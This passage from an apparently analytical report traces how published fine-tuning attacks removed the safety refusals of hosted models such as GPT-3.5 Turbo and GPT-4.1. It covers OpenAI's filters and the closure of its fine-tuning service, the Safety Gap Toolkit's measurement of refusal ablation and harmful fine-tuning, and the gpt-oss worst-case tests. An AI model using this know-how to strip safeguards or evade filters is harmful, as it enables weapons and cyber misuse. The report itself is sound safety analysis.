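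The effect of the warning from Qi and colleagues is less clear. In December the filter was still accepting openly harmful examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model they had tested. OpenAI may have considered that model too weak to justify a stricter filter, which would have rejected more customers with honest purposes. It may also have made changes that these tests didn't reveal, such as to its monitoring of models in use.

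OpenAI later rejected two of Chen and colleagues' training files when Pelrine and colleagues submitted them for GPT-4. This also looks like a response, because OpenAI knew about Chen and colleagues' work on leaked e-mail addresses. But the filter was stricter for GPT-4, so OpenAI might have rejected the files even if Chen and colleagues had never reported anything.

From the start, OpenAI required customers to apply for access to GPT-4 fine-tuning, so this restriction was not a reaction to the published attack. It made the attack harder to repeat than the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which anyone with a payment card could fine-tune.

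### Wider access in 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, six months after the first demonstration, OpenAI announced six improvements to its fine-tuning API, none of which was a safety check. They included better training metrics, a tool for comparing models side by side, and more settings in the customer's dashboard. Another improvement saved a version of the model after every pass through the training file, which gave the provider more versions to check. Qi and colleagues' tests with different numbers of passes suggest that the versions saved from a single job can differ greatly in safety.

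The announcement also shows why OpenAI wanted more customers to use fine-tuning. The job-search company Indeed had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations. The fine-tuned model needed 80 per cent fewer tokens in its prompt. This made each message cheaper and faster, and Indeed went from sending fewer than one million messages a month to about 20 million. OpenAI offered larger customers help from its staff in building custom models.

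That summer OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini and then GPT-4o to every developer on a paid plan, without the application process that had kept most developers from fine-tuning GPT-4. It relied instead on its checks, including tests of the fine-tuned models, which can catch harm that a training-data filter misses. The paper by Qi and colleagues came before these tests but didn't necessarily lead to them, because OpenAI had reason to test fine-tuned models once any paying developer could make them.

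OpenAI was also closing older models to training. On 29 August 2024, it told customers that they could not start new fine-tuning jobs on babbage-002 or davinci-002 after 28 October, and recommended GPT-4o mini instead. Models that customers had already trained kept working. OpenAI would later close the whole fine-tuning service in the same two stages, first ending new training and then retiring the trained models.

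The delay between releasing a model and opening it to fine-tuning also shrank. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and customers could first apply to fine-tune it eight months later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and opened it to fine-tuning the same day, so outside researchers had no time to study the model before customers could change it.

In May 2025, OpenAI became more selective again and limited o4-mini fine-tuning to organisations that had verified their identity. Verification makes it harder for a customer to return under a new name after OpenAI closes an account, but it doesn't make the model harder to alter.

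OpenAI continued to widen access after researchers published attacks. It paid a bug bounty for the attack in *No, of Course I Can!*, a paper published in February 2025, but opened GPT-4.1 to self-serve fine-tuning in April. In July, Murphy and colleagues reported that jailbreak-tuning also worked on GPT-4.1, and OpenAI kept the model open to fine-tuning.

OpenAI never added GPT-5, first released in August 2025, to its self-serve fine-tuning service. Some developers believed that selected customers could fine-tune it. Whatever OpenAI's reason, withholding fine-tuning from the wider public kept outsiders from using it to remove the model's safeguards.

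### OpenAI closes the service

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire a group of older models, to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. These included fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. OpenAI suggested newer models as replacements, but customers couldn't fine-tune those. When one customer asked on OpenAI's developer forum whether the company was giving up on fine-tuning, the reply was no, but on 7 May OpenAI told developers that it was giving up on fine-tuning.

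| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can no longer start a training job |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start one |
| 23 October 2026 | End date for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 15 December 2026 | No customer can start a job (OpenAI first set this for 6 January 2027) |
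| 14 January 2027 | End date for fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

The first two steps sorted customers by how they had used the service, not by the risk they posed. Researchers and attackers who had never run a fine-tuning job both lost access at once. A customer who had trained a harmful model in 2025 and was still using it could keep training new models. The 60-day rule was also easy to meet. The 60 days before 2 July began on 3 May, so a customer who read the announcement on 7 May still had eight weeks to use an old model and stay eligible.

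Sawers (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that OpenAI would add no models or features while it wound the service down, which meant self-serve customers would not be able to fine-tune GPT-5. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), a thread on the developer forum, one customer pointed out that only the GPT-4.1 models were still available for supervised training, and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Another replied that the end date for o4-mini had been "the first sign that fine-tuning was doomed".

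#### An earlier cutoff

OpenAI later shortened the timetable. In mid-November 2026, its retirement page still gave 6 January 2027 as the last date for new jobs. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), based on vendors' pages checked on 26 November, quotes an OpenAI notice moving the cutoff earlier and lists the new date as 15 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), also a secondary source, gives the same date.

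The last three weeks of training would have been of little use, because OpenAI had announced in October that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January. A model trained on 6 January would have worked for eight days. This may explain the earlier cutoff, although the part of the notice that Digital Matters quotes does not include a reason.

#### Whether the October shutdown happened

OpenAI very probably shut down the models due to end on 23 October. TecAdmin confirms that o4-mini shut down that day. By mid-November, OpenAI had also removed the October group from its list of upcoming shutdowns, where a postponed model would still have appeared. Neither source names the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the fine-tuned models ended on schedule, customers could use fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for a little over three years and fine-tuned o4-mini for less than 18 months.

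OpenAI defines "shut down" as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard service. It says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but doesn't say whether this option covers fine-tuned models. Without dedicated capacity, no model that customers trained through the self-serve service should still be running after 14 January 2027.

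#### Trained models no longer outlive the original

When OpenAI announced in November 2023 that it would retire an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it told customers that models they had already fine-tuned from that version would not be affected. In 2026, it decided to retire fine-tuned models together with their base models.

Honest customers lose work they paid for under the new rule, and one person in the forum thread asked whether the money and computing time would be wasted. The rule also has a clear safety benefit, because every fine-tuned model now has an end date, even if OpenAI never finds out that it is harmful. Under the old rule, a model whose safeguards someone had removed could stay in service after OpenAI had replaced the original with a safer version.

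The October announcement also gave customers only three months' notice, less than they expected. A participant in the forum thread had predicted six months before GPT-4.1 shut down, and OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models. Its policy allows a faster retirement when "safety or compliance concerns" require it, and sets a three-month minimum for specialised versions of a model. OpenAI doesn't state on its page which of these rules, if either, applied to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the short notice is not evidence that it retired them for safety.

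### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting had become cheaper and faster. As a result, it wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI doesn't mention safety in the passages Sawers quotes, the parts of the email that a customer posted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* on the developer forum, the timetable on the retirement page, or the note it added to its April 2024 announcement.

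The explanation is plausible for many customers. OpenAI had promoted fine-tuning largely as a way to get a consistent tone or format, which a model that follows instructions well can often produce from a prompt. Sawers reports a similar explanation from Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss said a small group of companies with their own specialists and hardware now trains models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, called fine-tuning too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users, but didn't specify what he meant by risky.

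Many of the people who make this argument stand to gain from it. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells software for the approach that would replace fine-tuning, and Arize also benefits if developers spend their money on testing instead of training. Sawers also presents OpenAI's decision as what Jeremy Howard, a pioneer of fine-tuning, recommended in 2023. But Howard wanted to replace fine-tuning with continuing the model's original training on new text, whereas OpenAI is telling its customers to write prompts.

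Some customers still needed fine-tuning. One developer used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano to classify text because it answered quickly, and complained that GPT-5 nano could not do the job correctly without fine-tuning. Customers who lose fine-tuning may also need longer prompts. Indeed's would have been five times as long without it. Newer models may need fewer instructions, depending on the task, but some cost more. TecAdmin calculates that the model OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input.

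One customer suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money, and another that it needed the computing power for other things. Neither offered evidence, but both ideas are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since a company trying to save money or computing power has reason to cut a service that fewer people use.

Safety could have been an additional motive, though there is no direct evidence for this. Closing the service ends a method of attack that OpenAI's checks had never fully stopped. But the closure doesn't look like an emergency measure, because active customers could continue training for another seven months, and OpenAI did not withdraw existing fine-tuned models early or require a new review of them. It also retired several other developer products around the same time, including its platform for evaluating models, its tool for building agents, and its stored prompts, which fits a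 general reduction in the number of products it had to maintain.

### What Google, Anthropic and Microsoft still offer

In May 2026, Sawers reported that despite OpenAI's decision, businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft's position is especially important because the company offers OpenAI's models.

| Service | Closed models open to fine-tuning | Access | Position in 2026 |
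|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and o4-mini | From July 2026, recent users only | No new jobs from 15 December |
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview | Azure customers; selected customers for GPT-5 | Still offered |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini models, including 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Google Cloud customers | Still offered in May |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon cloud customers | Still offered in May |

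#### Microsoft

Microsoft lets selected customers fine-tune GPT-5, which OpenAI's own service never offered. OpenAI's notices concern its own platform and don't mention Azure, so a customer who can no longer train GPT-4.1 with OpenAI may be able to train it with Microsoft, which applies its own filter and safety test. That option may remain after OpenAI's fine-tuning service ends on 14 January 2027.

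It is unclear how long Microsoft will continue to offer fine-tuning of OpenAI models. Its technical reference for programmers, *Create a fine-tuning job*, still describes how to start a job on an OpenAI model. But the four models it names include babbage-002 and davinci-002, which OpenAI closed to new training in October 2024, so Microsoft's separate list of models is a better guide to what customers can train today.

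Researchers had already removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when Microsoft introduced its checks alongside GPT-4 fine-tuning. Microsoft was therefore guarding against a known type of attack, although its documentation of the checks doesn't link them to any particular study.

#### Google

Google's known response was the weakest. When Murphy and colleagues published their tests in July 2025, 21 months after the first demonstration on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vertex AI did not filter training data. Earlier published attacks had mostly targeted OpenAI, but they showed a risk for any company that lets customers train its models.

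Google also let customers fine-tune stronger models over time. Murphy and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro for their 2026 study of copied books. The service blocked some of the copied passages, which protected publishers but does not stop a model from giving original answers to dangerous questions.

#### Anthropic and Amazon

Anthropic let outsiders fine-tune only the small Claude 3 Haiku, not Sonnet or Opus. This was narrower access than OpenAI offered, but neither this restriction nor Amazon's training-data filter protected Haiku itself from the attack by Murphy and colleagues.

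Anthropic's most visible response to this kind of attack has been research. Several of its employees worked with Sel and colleagues on the attack on Haiku 4.5 and published the result. Other developers can learn from the study what to defend against, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or Amazon changed the service customers use. Sawers doesn't specify which Claude models Bedrock customers could still fine-tune in May 2026.

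## How far hosted fine-tuning closes the gap between closed and open-weight models

Microsoft, Google and Amazon still let customers fine-tune closed models. But someone who wants a model without refusals can also download an open-weight one and alter it, or look for an already altered copy. The Stanford brief claimed in one passage that fine-tuning leaves most closed models with the same risks as open ones. That depends on what the provider can still do after a successful attack. The attack is also more useful if the closed model is stronger than the open ones.

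### Measuring the gap on open-weight models

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes software for measuring how much dangerous capability a model's safeguards suppress. The paper comes from FAR.AI, the institute behind the jailbreak-tuning attacks. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

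Ideally, researchers would ask realistic dangerous questions and mark the replies against expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark, and they think publishing one could be a security risk in itself. They therefore measure willingness and knowledge separately and multiply the results:

effective dangerous capability ≈ share of harmful requests answered × share of knowledge questions answered correctly

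The willingness test uses 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and the StrongREJECT judge decides whether the model complied. The knowledge test uses WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related science. For these, the toolkit compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its first token and takes the highest, rather than waiting for a reply, so a refusal can't lower the knowledge score. In a third test, another language model rates the answers to 100 trivia questions to check whether the model has become worse in general.

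They removed safeguards in several ways, including fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and fine-tuning on harmless examples. They also used refusal ablation, which weakens the internal signal for refusing by editing the weights directly, without training. The table gives the biology results for five Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights.

| Measure | With safeguards | Safeguards removed |
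|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | Typically under 5% | Up to 95% |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | About 55% (smallest model) to 85% (largest) | Not significantly different |
| Effective dangerous capability | Under 0.05 for most models | Rises with model size |
| Quality of trivia answers | – | Typically 10 to 30 points lower after fine-tuning, almost unchanged after refusal ablation |

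Because removing safeguards hardly affected the models' knowledge, the gap is roughly the knowledge score multiplied by the rise in compliance. If compliance rose from 5 to 95 per cent in every model, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. This measure probably understates how much the gap grows with model size, because a model that guesses among four options gets 25 per cent right. After a correction for guessing, the knowledge score is 40 per cent for the smallest model and 80 per cent for the largest.

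With their safeguards on, the models scored about the same regardless of size, except for the 70-billion-weight model, which complied much more often. A developer who tested only the released versions would therefore have had little reason to worry more about the largest model than the smallest.

Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but two model families are too few to establish a general rule. They also warn that the product is only a proxy. It overstates the danger if a model does well on exam questions but answers dangerous questions poorly.

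### From open weights to a hosted model

Dombrowski and colleagues write that attacks on a model's weights apply only to open-weight models, since users can't access the weights of closed ones. They don't discuss one exception, hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer's data changes the weights even though the customer never sees them.

Customers can therefore use supervised fine-tuning on hosted models, but not refusal ablation, which requires access to the weights. This puts them at a disadvantage, because refusal ablation is cheaper and preserved the quality of ordinary answers, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it. The loss was smaller in larger models, so it may be small for GPT-4.1, which is presumably large.

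The loss appeared only in the open-ended answers, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. Murphy and colleagues gave their jailbreak-tuned OpenAI models a multiple-choice test, which could have missed the same kind of damage.

Outside researchers can't easily calculate a safety gap for a hosted model. The toolkit's knowledge test needs the probabilities behind an answer, which a provider may not reveal. Any gap they measured would also reflect the effect of the provider's filters. Multiplying compliance and accuracy by a third factor, the share of harmful answers that the filters let through, could account for this. An altered model with 95 per cent compliance and 85 per cent accuracy has an effective dangerous capability of about 0.81. If the provider's filters stopped nine in ten of its harmful answers, that would fall to about 0.08.

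The calculation assumes that the filters work equally well against every attacker. Sel and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned model can evade strong classifiers, so for a skilled attacker the third factor may be much closer to one.

### What each kind of access allows

| | Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Control of training | Customer supplies data and chooses a few settings; provider runs the job | Complete, including direct changes to the weights |
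| Cost | From under $1 to about $50 a job in the published attacks, then a charge for use | Usually free to download; user pays for hardware |
| Logging | Provider can record the training file, requests and answers | None on the user's own machine |
| Filters at use | Provider can run them, and a training job can't switch them off | Only those the user decides to keep |
| Identity checks | Possible; OpenAI required them for o4-mini | None for someone who already has a copy |
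| Withdrawing an altered model | Provider can shut it down | Impossible once others have it |
| Copying an altered model | Customer never receives the weights | Unlimited |

Fine-tuning a large open-weight model takes substantial hardware. The toolkit can fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion weights on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Llama 3.1 405B was too big for it, so Dombrowski and colleagues had to alter a compressed version separately. An attacker with $50 and no technical skill would find OpenAI's service much easier, though downloading a model that someone else has altered is easier still.

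Open weights give an attacker complete control of training, though this may be a smaller advantage than it appears. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI simulated an attacker with access to the company's own reinforcement learning system and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. The researchers removed the refusals of gpt-oss and then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and giving the model a web browser. In cybersecurity, none of the extra methods they tried added more than four percentage points. A hosted customer who only removes the refusals may therefore get much of what a richer attacker could get from the weights.

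### What survives a successful attack

A successful attack removes the refusals. The provider's other protections stay in place, but they differ in how much they are worth afterwards.

Any filters the provider has installed keep working after fine-tuning. But Murphy and colleagues complained in February 2025 that developers lacked even a simple filter for the models' answers. The difference between hosted and open models was therefore smaller in practice at that time than it appears in the table.

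Logging lets the provider find out later which account trained the model, what was in the training file and what the model wrote, though it doesn't prevent misuse. The provider can also search for other customers who uploaded something similar. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no provider has these records, so a government investigating an attack has to start from the attacker's computer, which it may not find.

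Withdrawing access to a fine-tuned model prevents further use, but someone who wanted a single procedure may already have it. Withdrawal is more disruptive to a fraudster who needs the model to write thousands of messages, or a hacker who relies on it throughout a long intrusion. Shutting down a model at one company also doesn't affect versions hosted elsewhere. Microsoft announced that it would be the only provider of GPT-4o fine-tuning from April 2026, and it lists 31 March 2027 as the retirement date for customers' deployed fine-tuned GPT-4o models.

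The most important limit is probably that customers can't copy a hosted model. One competent person can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and upload the result, which others can then use without having that skill. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* notes that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. A customer who alters a hosted model can share it only by relaying other people's requests through a single account, which the provider can monitor and close.

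A closed model that users can fine-tune still poses less risk than an open-weight one, as long as the provider uses its remaining power to filter, monitor and investigate. If the provider does none of these, most of that difference in risk disappears.

### Whether the closed models were stronger

An attacker has little reason to target a hosted model if a better open-weight model is free. This is the most testable version of the view that such attacks add little harm, and whether a better open-weight model exists depends on the date.

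Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. The next table compares Epoch's May 2026 scores for closed models that customers could fine-tune with those for a leading open-weight model available at the same time.

| Date | Closed model | ECI | Open-weight model | ECI | Closed model's lead |
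|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 117.9 | Llama 2 70B | 113.1 | 5 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 (by application) | 121.8 | Yi-34B | 117.4 | 4 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 129.3 | Llama 3.1 405B | 129.1 | 0 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 137.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.9 | −2 |
| May 2025 | o4-mini (verified organisations) | 146.9 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.9 | 7 |
| May 2026 | GPT-4.1 | 137.6 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | −14 |
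| May 2026 | o4-mini | 146.9 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | −5 |

In 2023, OpenAI's service gave an attacker a better model than the open ones. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because Epoch's score for GPT-3.5 Turbo is for the November 2023 version, which came a month after the first attack. The January 2024 version scored 114.2, barely above Llama 2. GPT-4 stayed ahead of the open models for longer, until Meta's Llama 3 70B narrowly passed it in April 2024.

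When OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to every paying developer in August 2024, the model no longer had an advantage over open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B had come out four weeks earlier with nearly the same score. Llama 3.1 405B is difficult to run, but Qwen 2.5 72B matched its score in September and is small enough for the toolkit to fine-tune on a single machine.

On the day OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and opened it to fine-tuning, the model already scored slightly below an open-weight model. It was 5 points behind o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released the previous December. GPT-4.1 was the strongest of the nine closed models that Murphy and colleagues attacked in work published in July 2025. By then, an updated version of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, released in May, scored almost 5 points higher than GPT-4.1. Claude 3 Haiku scored 117.6, below open models from early 2024.

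The exception is o4-mini, which was about 7 points ahead of the best open models in the comparison when OpenAI opened it to reinforcement fine-tuning on 7 May 2025. A new version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came within about a point of it in July, and Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026. For at least the first months, o4-mini was the only fine-tunable OpenAI model that could have given an attacker a clear gain in general ability over open models, and only verified organisations could train it.

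#### How much the comparison can bear

Each of Epoch's scores has a margin of error of several points. The range is 135.1 to 142.9 for GPT-4.1 and 137.4 to 145.2 for DeepSeek-R1, so it is uncertain which was ahead in April 2025. The range for Kimi K2.6 begins at 148.4, well above the top of GPT-4.1's range.

The open models may also look better on the index than they are. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because people who run them often send their questions to outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly.

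Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026 at 8 points. If the true gap were 16, a rough correction would lower Kimi K2.6's score from 151.6 to about 144, still 6 points above GPT-4.1 but 3 points below o4-mini. A similar correction would erase DeepSeek-R1's small lead over GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By May 2026, then, an attack on GPT-4.1 offered little extra ability with or without the correction. Whether an attack on o4-mini offered more depends on how far one trusts the benchmarks.

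General ability also differs from dangerous ability. In the one direct comparison, from August 2025, OpenAI used the same training data to remove refusals from both o4-mini and gpt-oss, then tested them on biology. They did about equally well, although Epoch rates gpt-oss 6 points lower overall. So even o4-mini's lead may not have meant better help with biological weapons, at least after gpt-oss was released.

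The hosted service was still more convenient, but that advantage fades too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year.

None of this applies to harms that depend on one model, such as the release of e-mail addresses that GPT-3.5 Turbo memorised, or to customers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

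### If a provider opened a frontier model

The figures for 2026 are reassuring because every model that OpenAI still let users fine-tune was more than a year old by May.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 158.2. If OpenAI had opened it to fine-tuning immediately, an attacker who got past the checks would have had a model about 7 points stronger than Kimi K2.6, which came out the same week. That lead is as large as o4-mini's was in May 2025. Microsoft's private preview of GPT-5 is a milder case because GPT-5 was 4 points ahead of the best open model in the comparison when it was released in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 has since matched or passed it.

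Epoch AI equates the 8-point gap with a lag of about four months. By its measure, the best models improve by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because scores jump with each release, and the lag depends on when a closed model first reached a given level. Epoch AI also found in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. The top open model in that area was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

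A lead of four to seven months is short but may still matter. If a new model can find security holes that no earlier model could, software companies can use those months to repair them before everyone has the same ability. If the provider offers fine-tuning on the day of release, attackers who get past its safeguards would have the same head start. The provider could avoid this by delaying fine-tuning until open-weight models had caught up, but then honest customers could never customise a model better than the ones they could download.

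### Testing models with the safeguards off

If customers can remove a model's refusals, testing the released model doesn't show how it will behave without them. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what developers of open-weight models had published by mid-2025 and found no sign that the leading developers had tested their models with refusals removed. Meta reported that it had assessed the risk from weapons of mass destruction but didn't give its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 included a brief section showing that the model seldom complied with harmful requests. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

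A month later, OpenAI published the most thorough public example of the alternative, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model card argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release has to cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. OpenAI therefore made the altered versions of gpt-oss described above and tested whether they reached "High" capability under its own safety framework. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

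The biology results show that refusals can hide much of a model's ability. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat OpenAI's approximate human-expert baseline of 20 per cent. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than a version of o3 without refusals on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, the two models scored about the same on average.

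In cybersecurity, by contrast, gpt-oss never refused any of the tasks, so there were no safeguards to remove and the safety gap was close to zero. The model was limited by its ability, and no model in the study, including o3, solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. That finding soon became outdated. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

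OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, and the company released it. The researchers caution that their training data were limited and that they didn't give the rival open models the same treatment, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to earlier ones, since many small increases in capability could make open models dangerous without any single release looking important.

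The argument in the model card applies equally to a hosted fine-tuning service, because its customers can also modify the model. The altered o4-mini is the closest OpenAI's study comes to such a test, but OpenAI made it to learn whether removing biology texts from gpt-oss's training data had made a difference. The paper came out three months after customers could start fine-tuning o4-mini, and it doesn't describe any private tests OpenAI may have run before that launch.

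Unlike the test for gpt-oss, a test for a hosted launch would give the attacker only the data upload and settings that customers get, so it wouldn't need a seven-figure budget. The testers would have to examine the altered model's answers both with and without the provider's filters, to measure how much protection the filters add. They would also need to compare the model with the best open-weight model at the time, and repeat the comparison as closed and open-weight models improve. The provider can act on a bad result even after launch by closing the service, whereas OpenAI can't recall gpt-oss.
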